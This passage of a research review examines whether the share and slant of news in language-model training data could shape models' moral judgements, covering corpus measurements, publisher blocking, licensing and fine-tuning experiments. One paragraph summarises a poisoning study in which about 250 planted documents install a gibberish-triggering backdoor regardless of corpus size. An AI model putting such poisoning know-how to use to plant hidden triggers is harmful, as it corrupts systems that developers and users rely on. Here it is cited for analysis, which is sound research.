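Both facts are true because the web consists mostly of small sites. Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites in their corpus with more than a thousand pages and 14.7 million with fewer, so a site can rank near the top with only a few hundredths of a per cent of the text. Newspapers rank high because each has published many pages at one address, whereas recipes or repair guides are spread over thousands of addresses, none of them large.

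The Post's 13% is higher than the 9.0% in the newer corpus partly because the Post classified whole sites. It therefore counted everything on a newspaper's site as news, including recipes, film reviews and crosswords.

In 2023 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, reported that the curated datasets used to train some popular models over-represented publishers' content by a factor of between 5 and almost 100, compared with Common Crawl. The association was arguing that AI companies owed its members money, so it had an interest in reporting a large number. The claim is somewhat plausible, given what OpenAI has said about GPT-3's sources. But the factor doesn't measure how much of a dataset is publishers' content. If a group of newspapers made up 0.05% of Common Crawl, it would still make up only 5% of a dataset that over-represented it by a factor of 100.

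AI companies have an interest in playing down how much journalism they train on. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company replied in January 2024 that news was "a tiny slice of overall training data" but gave no figure.

### How much would be enough?

Even a small share of the training data can be a lot of text. If news articles were 4% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining run, they would total 236 billion tokens, or more than 200 million articles of a thousand tokens each, over ten times what anyone could read in a lifetime. But when the share stays the same, the amount of other text grows in proportion, and a model learns from all of it.

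Nobody knows what share of news would be enough to change a model's moral judgements, and some related work suggests that the overall share may be the wrong measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in training text to make models produce gibberish whenever they met a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough, even for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the number hardly depended on how much other text there was. The phrase appeared nowhere else, so no other text counteracted the planted documents. That situation is closer to a narrow topic that few kinds of text cover, such as the duties of a parish clerk, than to lying or stealing, which come up in every kind of text.

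That is a reason to measure the share of news separately for each subject. Wettig and colleagues have released their corpus with every page labeled by topic and format, so anyone could count how much of the writing on crime and law, for example, consists of news articles. A high share would support premise 3 for that subject even if news were rare overall.

### Which publishers refuse

Figures from old crawls may be out of date, because many publishers now try to keep AI companies out. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) that a site does not want. Compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite research finding that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New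 Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*, complain that technology firms sometimes ignore such signals or hide where their crawlers come from.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Of these, 34.2% refused GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training text for OpenAI. Among the million most visited websites of all kinds, only 10.6% did. The refusals also differed sharply by type of outlet:

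| Outlets rated as | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High in factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

One would expect this to give less careful outlets a larger share of the remaining news. To test this, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a widely used English corpus made from Common Crawl. Outlets rated high in factual reporting fell from 0.46% of tokens to 0.26%. Strongly partisan outlets rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left.

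Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't state the denominator for the partisan outlets' percentages. It can't be the same as for the 0.26%, because partisan outlets would then account for nearly half of FineWeb. The percentages are most likely shares of the text from sites with a political rating. The paper's discussion also gives larger increases than its results do, for a different pair of periods, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the change, and paywalls or the growth of other sites could have contributed.

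They also didn't measure news as a whole, so their results can't show whether FineWeb now contains less of it. The results suggest that the kind of news in it has changed. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because studies of news values have mostly examined established newspapers and broadcasters, and many of those are disappearing from the newest crawls.

News outlets that now block crawlers remain in older crawls, so a developer who keeps old copies loses only the new articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu and found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from those same pages.

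In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, sent Common Crawl a legal demand to stop copying its members' protected content and to remove what it already held. The trade body also questioned whether Common Crawl had complied with earlier requests. Common Crawl's list of sites that have opted out includes the BBC, *The Guardian* and Reuters, and one entry covers more than 900 news websites. Even if Common Crawl deleted its whole archive, developers who had downloaded it would still have their copies.

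The same month, Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reported that publishers were adding contracts to their websites' terms that allow copying only for search, and that they planned to sue firms that didn't pay. Local papers are also withdrawing from archives. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, counted more than 340 American local news sites that limit what the Internet Archive can save, according to Techdirt's *internet archive* page.

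### Licensing deals

Some publishers have sold AI companies access to their articles. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023 and with the *Financial Times* and News Corp in 2024, and Amazon signed one with *The New York Times* in 2025. The Axel Springer and *New York Times* deals covered both training and showing summaries to users. Not all deals are about training, however. The agreement that *The Washington Post* announced with OpenAI in 2025 was for summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT's answers.

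Publishers that make a deal with one AI company often refuse others. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. By October 2026, Macpherson and Tumadóttir had described exclusive agreements as a way for powerful firms to lock up data. Different companies' models may therefore learn from different newspapers, so a finding about the news in one model's training data would not automatically apply to another's.

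Licensed archives are valuable but small by the standards of pretraining. A newspaper that published 150 articles a day for 40 years, at a thousand tokens each, would have an archive of about 2.2 billion tokens, or 0.04% of a 5.9-trillion-token corpus. Twenty such archives would make up less than 1%. They could have more influence if a developer repeated them many times or saved them for the end of training, but the companies don't announce such details.

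### News that models wrote

Some of the news in recent crawls comes from language models. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detection program on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in summer 2025. It marked about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. This figure is an estimate because detectors make mistakes, and some of the researchers work for the company that sells the detector.

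The problem may be worse outside established newspapers. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues checked the 250 largest sites in several of their South Slavic corpora for machine-generated text, machine translation and garbled characters. Sites with these faults supplied 15% of all texts in the 2024 crawl, compared with 1% in a crawl from 2021 and 2022. The researchers removed these sites and blame the increase on the spread of text generators. They don't report how many of the sites presented themselves as news.

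How AI-written news affects the hypothesis depends on which part of the work the model did. If a reporter attends a council meeting and has a model write it up, a person has still chosen the event, so news values operate much as before, but the wording may reflect the habits of a post-trained assistant. A site that automatically rewrites other outlets' stories repeats their choices, so the same few events fill more of the corpus. In either case, researchers can no longer assume that a moral slant in recent news came from a newsroom.

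### What the companies keep to themselves

All the precise figures above describe corpora that researchers can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the share of journalism in their training text, how often they repeat it or how much of it they license. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI didn't disclose even the general composition of the data. Meta published a little more about Llama 3 in 2024: roughly half of its tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. News could make up any share of the general knowledge category.

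European law now requires companies to publish a summary of what they train general-purpose models on. The European Commission's template requires them to name the sites that supplied the most text, but not to state how much of the corpus each supplied. Readers could easily mistake a high rank on such a list for a large share of the corpus, as people did with C4.

Users can't tell how much journalism a model was trained on by watching a chatbot answer questions. Many assistants search the web while they answer, and may cite five newspapers in one reply. These articles become part of the prompt and don't change the model's weights. A chatbot could adopt a newspaper's framing from them even if its model had never trained on any news, but the framing would be gone in the next conversation, so it wouldn't be a learned norm. Anyone testing the hypothesis therefore has to switch search off.

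Publishers treat training and retrieval differently. Among the million most visited sites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% refused OpenAI's training crawler but only 6.5% refused the one that fetches pages at a user's request. They also point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, an article that a chatbot fetched for a user could end up in the next model's training text, even though the newspaper had refused the training crawler.

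## Whether a model takes what is reported for what is right

Premise 4 is that models turn the slant of the news into norms. A model might misjudge how common an act is because newspapers report it so often or so seldom. It might also misjudge whether the act is acceptable. Researchers have studied the first mistake, which is factual, for more than a decade, but there is much less evidence on the second.

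### How text misstates the world

Reporting bias is the mismatch between what happens and what people write about. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) looked for it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

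| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the mentions include crashes from other years and countries. Still, each plane crash got around 2,700 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. A ratio like this works like the selection weights that made rare conflicts half of an invented town's news.

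Journalists are responsible for only part of this. Gordon and Van Durme attribute reporting bias to the way nearly everyone who writes or talks leaves out what the listener already knows and dwells on what is interesting. They expect the bias to differ between genres, and even between newspapers, but they didn't measure this. If a model overestimates how common murder is, crime novels may have contributed as much as crime reports.

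Text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that drivers who hit trees are often hurt. A model could learn what usually happens from enough of these hints, even though few people state it.

### Do models correct for it?

Early language models did not overcome reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things are written about and how often they happen. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on openings such as "The person is". They compared the verbs the models favoured with how often people do these things in a lifetime, according to American statistics. On a standard measure of mismatch, where 0 is perfect agreement, raw word counts scored 2.94. All three models were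 further from reality, with RoBERTa at 3.08 and both BERT and GPT-2 at 3.77.

The errors also varied with the training text. BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated how often newsworthy events happen, such as people being murdered or arrested. One version of GPT-2 continued a story about a man with a parking ticket by having the police arrest him.

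However, this test measures which text a model predicts will come next, and a model that predicts text well ought to score murder above breathing. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't estimates of frequency. A modern assistant has trained on crime statistics as well as crime stories, and can probably state a murder rate when asked. The exaggeration may matter more when nobody asks for a number, such as when a user wants to know whether to worry about a new neighbour.

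Making models larger may not remove the bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. Caption writers seldom count objects or say where they are relative to each other. In one widely used collection, only about 0.1% of captions used spatial language in a way that could teach a model about position. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not produce the missing skills, but captions from people instructed to include such details helped.

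Those models had too few examples of a skill, which is a different problem from having too many reports of murder, but the explanation also applies to news. If every newspaper ignores neighbours who settle a dispute over a fence, adding more newspapers to the training data won't supply the missing cases. Other text might, and Kamath and colleagues say that purpose-built collections of common sense solved the problem of murder and breathing in text models.

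Other recent tests suggest the problem is not fully solved. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models and found that in most of the settings tested, the models lacked the knowledge to judge how typical an event is. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models could tell possible events from impossible ones when the possible events were typical, but not reliably when they were improbable. That study tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a sentence gives a lifeless thing a role that only a living thing can fill, or the reverse.

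*OptimismBench* (2026) measured whether models' probability estimates lean towards good or bad outcomes. Its results suggest that the training text is not the main cause of these leanings. On questions about health habits, such as whether somebody will keep up an exercise routine, GPT-5.4-mini leaned optimistic by 20 percentage points and a Claude Sonnet model leaned pessimistic by 10. The topic explained only 1.4% of the variation in leanings. If grim news coverage were the main cause, most models would probably be pessimistic about the same topics. The large differences between models are easier to explain by what each developer did in training.

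People have a similar bias. *CogBias* (2026) cites older research in which people overestimated memorable dangers such as homicides and plane crashes, and other work linking such errors to the media. So a model that exaggerates the risk of murder might agree with the public, as would one that says morality is declining.

### Estimates of danger

*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) comes close to testing how crime coverage affects a model. Nguyen and Lin asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles, then compared the ratings with police records of violent crime.

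The models were partly right. The correlation between a neighbourhood's rating and its crime rate should be −1, meaning that the two rankings are exactly opposite. Depending on the model, it ranged from −0.38 to −0.80 in Chicago and from −0.12, which is indistinguishable from no relationship, to −0.73 in Los Angeles.

The models also gave lower safety ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents. Nguyen and Lin describe two Los Angeles neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and average income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%. GPT-4o-mini rated the second 1.14 points less safe. All seven models showed this pattern in Los Angeles. In Chicago, crime and the share of Black residents rise together too closely for anyone to separate their effects.

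The penalty seems to depend more on what people write about a neighbourhood than on how often they mention it. Nguyen and Lin counted how often each neighbourhood's name appears in Dolma, a public training corpus, and the penalty didn't shrink for any model when they controlled for this. The penalty is also associated with the name itself. When they asked GPT-4o-mini about Chicago's neighbourhoods as if they were in Los Angeles, and about Los Angeles's as if they were in Chicago, the ratings hardly changed.

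These results are limited evidence about news. Correlations compare rankings, so a model that rated every neighbourhood ten times as dangerous as it is could still score perfectly, and reporting bias would produce that sort of error. No one can tell whether the stigma came from newspapers, property listings or forum gossip. A safety rating is also a belief about risk, although a user could easily take it as a judgement of the people who live there.

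Press freedom may be a clearer case of a model confusing what is reported about a country with conditions there. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in different countries with a human benchmark. The models rated 71% to 93% of countries, depending on the model, as less free than the benchmark did, and they underestimated press freedom most where the press was freest. This may be because a free press publishes many complaints about threats to its freedom and a censored press publishes few, so a model that relied on the number of complaints would rate freer countries too low. This is a guess that the ratings alone can't confirm.

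### Three routes from text to norm

A model that overestimates how common theft is could still condemn it, so these errors alone don't amount to norms. Premise 4 also requires that the content of the text somehow affect what the model judges acceptable. This could happen in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions for a model trained on a lot of crime news.

Frequency is one way a model could come to take what is reported for what is right. If it treats common acts as normal and normal acts as acceptable, training on many crime reports should make it more tolerant of crime. People reason a little like this. The psychologist Björn Lindström and colleagues reported in 2018 that people judged both selfish and generous acts to be more moral when they were common than when they were rare. But those people had seen others choose the behaviour they were judging, whereas a model gets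 only reports, and crime reports often mention that the offender went to prison.

Evaluative language would have the opposite effect. Crime reports put words such as "victim", "callous" and "jailed" close to the act. To predict such text, a model has to learn to associate theft with blame, and if this affects its own verdicts, they should become harsher. The neighbourhood study fits this route better than the first, since the words around a name seemed to matter more than how often the name appeared.

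The third route depends on who is speaking. Much of the judgement in crime news comes from police officers, prosecutors and judges, and a model might learn to give their views extra weight. It would then become harsher about whatever officials condemn and more lenient about whatever they excuse. It would treat a burglary as a serious wrong but might see little wrong with a landlord legally evicting a sick tenant, even if most people found that worse.

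The hypothesis about news values is too easy to confirm because it doesn't specify how training on news would change a model's moral judgments. If a model trained on crime news became more tolerant of theft than the public, a supporter could say that it had learned to treat common behavior as acceptable. If it became harsher, the supporter could say that it had picked up the tone of crime reporting. Researchers would have to state which direction they expect before they run the test.

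### A corpus of nothing but thefts

Researchers could separate the routes with an invented corpus of 10,000 short reports, all about thefts. They would write four versions of the corpus and further train a separate copy of a finished model on each. Then they would ask every copy how wrong it is to steal a bicycle and compare the answers with the original model's.

| Version of each report | If frequency matters | If evaluation matters | If the speaker matters |
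|---|---|---|---|
| A man took a bicycle from outside the library | More tolerant | No change | No change |
| A heartless man took a bicycle from outside the library | More tolerant | Harsher | No change |
| The same act; a judge calls it a disgrace and a neighbour calls it understandable | More tolerant | Roughly no change | Harsher |
| The same act; a neighbour calls it a disgrace and a judge calls it understandable | More tolerant | Roughly no change | More tolerant |

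The last two versions contain the same words of blame and excuse, so any difference between them must come from who says what.

In real news the routes would operate together and could hide one another. Let n be the number of reports and b the share of them that contain blame. Suppose each report makes the model more tolerant by a small amount t, and each blaming report also makes it harsher by h. The total change towards harshness is

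n(bh − t)

This is zero when b = t/h. If blame has five times the effect of a bare mention, the two effects cancel when a fifth of the reports contain blame. Researchers who trained a model on such a newspaper would find no change and might wrongly conclude that models don't learn norms from news. They could detect both effects by varying b.

The experiment has two practical problems. "Theft" and "stole" express blame, which is why the plain version uses "took". The rest of the model's training has also firmly shaped its judgments about theft, and 10,000 reports might not change them. Using an unfamiliar act with a made-up name would avoid both problems, but the results would reveal less about ordinary morality.

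A subtler difficulty is that a model may have learned what newspapers tend to report. They seldom print 10,000 reports of something that everybody accepts, so the model might take even neutral reports of an act as a sign that people object to it. Frequent reporting would then make the model judge the act more harshly instead of more leniently. The model would still be learning from news values, but its inference would often be correct, because much of what newspapers report is conduct that their readers condemn.

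### The Moral Choice Machine

An older experiment, *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), retrained a model on news and then measured its moral associations. The model was a sentence encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

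To score an act, they put it into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and compared the question with two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". If q is the list of numbers for the question, and a and b are those for the positive and negative answers, then

score = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

For example, invented cosines of 0.50 for yes and 0.55 for no would give a score of −0.05, where the minus sign means "don't". They averaged the score over ten questions, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?". In the original encoder, "kill people" scored −0.047, "kill time" scored 0.009 and "greet my friend" scored 0.036.

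They checked the method on 50 verbs with pleasant associations and 50 with unpleasant ones. The scores correlated at 0.73 with a separate measure of how pleasant each verb's associations were. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), a study by the same group, raised the correlation to 0.88 with a newer encoder.

They then retrained the encoder separately on several sets of text. Three came from the news agency Reuters: 107,000 sentences from 1987, 11.7 million from 1996–97 and 12.1 million from 2008–09. Others were digitised books from different centuries, with 231 million sentences from the nineteenth century alone. A small set combined four religious books, including the Bible and the Quran, with the constitutions of 193 countries. Part of the retraining task was to predict the sentences before and after a given one.

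Each retrained encoder ranked well over a hundred acts, with 1 the most positive. An asterisk marks acts whose words never occur together in that corpus, even across two neighbouring sentences.

| Act | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Religious and constitutional | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700s | Books 1800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love my parents | 22* | 83 | 70 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 44 |
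| Go to church | 94* | 19 | 27 | 11 | 110 | 73 | 57 |
| Be moral | 27 | 68 | 53 | 121 | 19 | 32 | 113 |
| Kill time | 51 | 76 | 1 | 16 | 63 | 79 | 24 |
| Steal money | 102 | 122 | 101 | 110 | 103 | 104 | 112 |
| Kill people | 107 | 123 | 84 | 67 | 75 | 98 | 122 |

Some of these results seem to support the hypothesis. "Love my parents" ranks 83rd and 70th in the two later news sets, compared with 13th to 44th in the books, as one might expect if news neglects private life. "Kill people" rises from 123rd in the 1996–97 news to 84th in the 2008–09 news. A supporter of the frequency route could argue that years of reports about killing had made it seem more acceptable.

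But other rows make it hard to read the table as a record of anyone's morals. "Kill time" ranks as the best act in the 2008–09 news. In the religious and constitutional texts, "be moral" ranks 121st, far below "kill people", and "travel to Germany" ranks second, although those words never occur together in the texts.

Reuters also does not represent journalism well. Much of its output was for banks and traders, so the text contains many company results and commodity prices. A low rank for loving one's parents may only reflect how seldom such reports mention parents. In the 1987 news, where the phrase never occurs, it ranked 22nd, higher than in the nineteenth-century books. The three sets also differ greatly in size. Each has only one ranking, so nobody can tell how much the ranks would shift if the retraining were repeated.

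Schramowski and colleagues showed that the score is easy to manipulate. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but changing the phrase to "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" raised the score to 0.019, which turned a "don't" into a "do". The method seems to respond largely to how pleasant the words are. It is therefore fair evidence that words of praise and blame leave traces in a model, which the evaluation route requires, but a poor measure of a learned norm.

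They proposed a better experiment, in which researchers would add or remove particular text and see how the scores change. Their own work compared whole corpora that differ in period, subject and vocabulary at once, and didn't compare any ranking with a survey of the public.

### Who is speaking, and whether to believe them

The speaker route requires models to keep track of who said what. Newspaper readers do this without effort, and give a court's finding more weight than a rival politician's accusation. A model that didn't keep track of speakers might absorb a slur from a quotation as readily as a fact from a public record.

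Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with 13 models and 132 news sources. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a particular source had given a certain figure, and asked for its answer again. The source's figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. A sensible reader would change their answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

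The models barely distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones. When the same claim came from two sources, the more reliable one had the larger effect only 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The size of the effect had a correlation of 0.03 with a source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were less influenced by false figures but no better at telling good sources from bad.

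The models did have some knowledge of which sources were reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each source before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published reliability scores. Rating the sources first also raised the correlation between reliability and the size of the change, but only to 0.09, which is still very low. So a model may be able to rate a website as unreliable and yet, unless prompted to consider reliability, give its claims almost as much weight as those from other sources.

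This is evidence against a strong version of the speaker route. If models' answers hardly change when a claim comes from a respected newspaper instead of a fringe website, they may not change much when it comes from a judge either. But the experiment tested numbers from outlets, not moral verdicts from officials. It also put the claims in the prompt, while the hypothesis is about what a model learns in training.

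Models can learn to weigh sources, at least in artificial conditions. In 2023 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on statements with two random tags, one for statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and one for statements that did not. In later training, the models made more use of new statements with the reliable tag. Newspapers have no such tags, but phrases like "the court found" and "a neighbour claimed" might work similarly.

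Later text can show who was right about a factual claim. If a minister predicts that a bridge will reopen in May, other articles will record whether it did. But no later event proves a moral claim, such as that the delay was a disgrace. A model could therefore learn from its corpus which speakers get their facts right, but on moral questions it could learn only whose views other people repeat, which in the news are often those of officials.

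## What happens when a model is trained further on news

Researchers can test premise 4 by training an existing model further on text they have chosen and measuring how its answers change. If two copies of a model differ only in the text they were further trained on, that text must have caused any systematic difference in their answers. Most such experiments have measured political opinions rather than moral judgements, but some political opinions, such as those about abortion or smacking children, are partly moral.

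### Six partisan corpora

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained separate copies of two small 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of six sets of text. News outlets and Reddit each supplied a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning set. The centrist Reddit set came from forums that aren't about politics. All six sets were about the same size. The Reddit sets had 800,000 to 950,000 posts each, or roughly 33 to 47 million tokens, which is far smaller than a modern corpus.

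Feng and colleagues measured the effect with the political compass test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. It produces an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Some of the social statements are plainly moral claims, for example that sex outside marriage is usually immoral or that good parents sometimes have to spank their children. Gallup and Pew ask the public about similar matters, but Feng and colleagues didn't compare the models' answers with survey results.

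RoBERTa only predicts missing words, so Feng and colleagues gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "oppose". GPT-2 wrote short replies, which a second program classified as agreement or disagreement. On 80 replies with a clear stance, the program's classifications matched those of human readers 97% of the time.

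Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The left-leaning Reddit posts shifted RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most other changes were small. Training on more text, or for more passes through it, did not push the models to the extremes.

The difference between news and social media matters more for the hypothesis. These are the average changes for RoBERTa:

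| Training text | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Social media | 1.60 | 0.61 |

News changed the economic score more, but social media changed the social score two and a half times as much as news did. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because newspapers often report on the economy, while political arguments online tend to be about "culture wars".

This is evidence against the idea that models learn social norms mainly from journalism. The sets were about the same size, so the gap doesn't come from having more Reddit text. Ordinary corpora may also contain more social media than news. After the DCLM-fasttext filter, comment sections and forums made up 12.4% of the text and news articles 3.9%. Multiplying each share by its effect in this experiment would give forums about eight times as much influence as news on the social score. This estimate is crude,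 because most forum posts have nothing to do with politics, but it doesn't support the view that newspapers dominate.

The reported average for the three Reddit sets is 1.60, but the left-leaning set alone moved the social score by 6.00, so the average size of the three changes must be at least 2.00. Changes in opposite directions probably partly cancelled out. If so, the 0.64 average for news could also hide larger movements to the left and right. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of partisan influence, but it matters less for a claim about news values, which concerns the change that all the news sets produce. Left-wing and right-wing newspapers have many news values in common, so an average in which partisan effects cancel comes closer to measuring that shared change.

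A bigger problem is that the questionnaire has no statements about how to treat people who make mistakes or when to accuse somebody in public. A model could have learned a norm about either from newspapers without its scores changing.

Feng and colleagues also split each set at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president. Copies trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the political centre than those trained on the earlier text. Editors' criteria for choosing stories probably changed much less over those years than politics did. This suggests that the models picked up the tone of public argument, which both newspapers and Reddit users reflect, more than any fixed newsroom standard.

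### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, doubt that tests like this measure anything stable. They found 12 studies that had given the political compass test to language models, and 10 had instructed the models to pick one of the four answers, none of them neutral. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an answer. In a sample of such replies, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, often with a phrase like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

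Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed GPT-3.5's answers. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its social score was −1.9 with one wording and −4.4 with another, a gap nearly four times the average change that further training on news produced in RoBERTa.

The format of the question also affected the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write something that took a clear stance on each statement, such as a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the open-ended one.

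This criticism applies only in part to Feng and colleagues, whose study was one of the two that didn't force a choice. They also used the same method before and after training, so any constant effect of the wording cancels out. But training might change a model's response to one wording and not to another. When they varied the wording, every model they checked was only moderately stable, and according to Röttger and colleagues, GPT-2 was the least stable of them. Wording is unlikely to explain a change of six points, but it might explain one of 0.64.

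*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still defends the test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different political questionnaires. It accepts that the fixed answers don't fully capture open-ended reasoning. This is a serious limitation for a test of learned norms, because whether a model condemns a colleague's mistake probably depends on the details of the case. Researchers would therefore need to ask about many specific cases, each in several wordings.

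### Verdicts on hate speech and false news

Feng and colleagues also gathered evidence that doesn't rely on the questionnaire. They trained the original RoBERTa and four of the partisan copies to recognise hate speech and false news. All five received the same later training, so any difference between them must have come from the earlier text or from chance. Labelling a message hate speech means judging it unacceptable, which is closer to a learned norm than agreeing with a slogan is.

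Overall scores for recognising hate speech hardly changed, but the copies differed in which targeted groups they scored best on. The table shows each copy's scores, out of 100, for recognising hate speech against five groups.

| Earlier training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
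| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The two left-leaning copies were better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the copy trained on right-leaning news was better at recognising it against Christians and men. The differences are only a point or two, and there are exceptions, such as the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts, which was the worst at recognising hatred of men.

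Similar double standards appeared with false news. One test item quoted Trump's 2016 claim that crime was reaching record levels, which the dataset labels as false. The original RoBERTa and both left-leaning copies also classified it as false, while both right-leaning copies classified it as true. The left-leaning copies made the opposite mistake with a claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices.

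These results give premise 4 some support, because text in which a filter found no open hatred still changed which messages a model flagged. They also show that a slant can survive later training, although training a model to sort messages into two categories is much simpler than turning it into an assistant. However, the slant was political, so the results provide little evidence about news values.

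RoBERTa and GPT-2 are now very old, but further training on selected text can still shift the politics of newer models. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, a far larger model, with copies trained further on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In simulated debates, the original model and the Wikipedia copy adopted the user's position relatively more often when the user was left-wing, while the Grokipedia copy did so more often when the user was right-wing.

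Both sources are encyclopedias, so the difference must come from their content rather than their genre. The experiment did not involve news or moral judgements, but it is some evidence for part of the speaker route because it shows that training text can change whose views a model gives weight to.

### Models with a media diet

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, did compare news-trained models with surveys of the public. They used BERT, another small model, released in 2018. It was suitable because it had trained only on Wikipedia and books, so the researchers supplied nearly all the journalism it learned from.

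Chu and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* or National Public Radio (NPR), with an average of 384 online articles each. In the spring of 2020, Pew Research Center had surveyed Americans about their main source of news and their views on the pandemic. The researchers could therefore compare the copy trained on Fox News, for example, with people who relied on Fox News.

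They turned each survey question into a sentence with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses was ___ to deal with the outbreak. The possible answers included "necessary" and "unnecessary". The score for an answer w was

s = P(w | news-trained copy) / P(w | original BERT)

with the probabilities of synonyms such as "required" added in. A score above 1 means that training on the news made the answer more likely.

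Across 256 combinations of question, answer and outlet, these scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of each audience that gave the answer, compared with 0.27 for the original BERT's probabilities. Copies trained on television or radio transcripts gave similar results. The method can pick up the general direction of an audience's views, but it is too imprecise to replace a poll. A correlation of 0.46 leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained, and predictions from the scores had an error of 0.235 on a scale where 1 is the whole audience.

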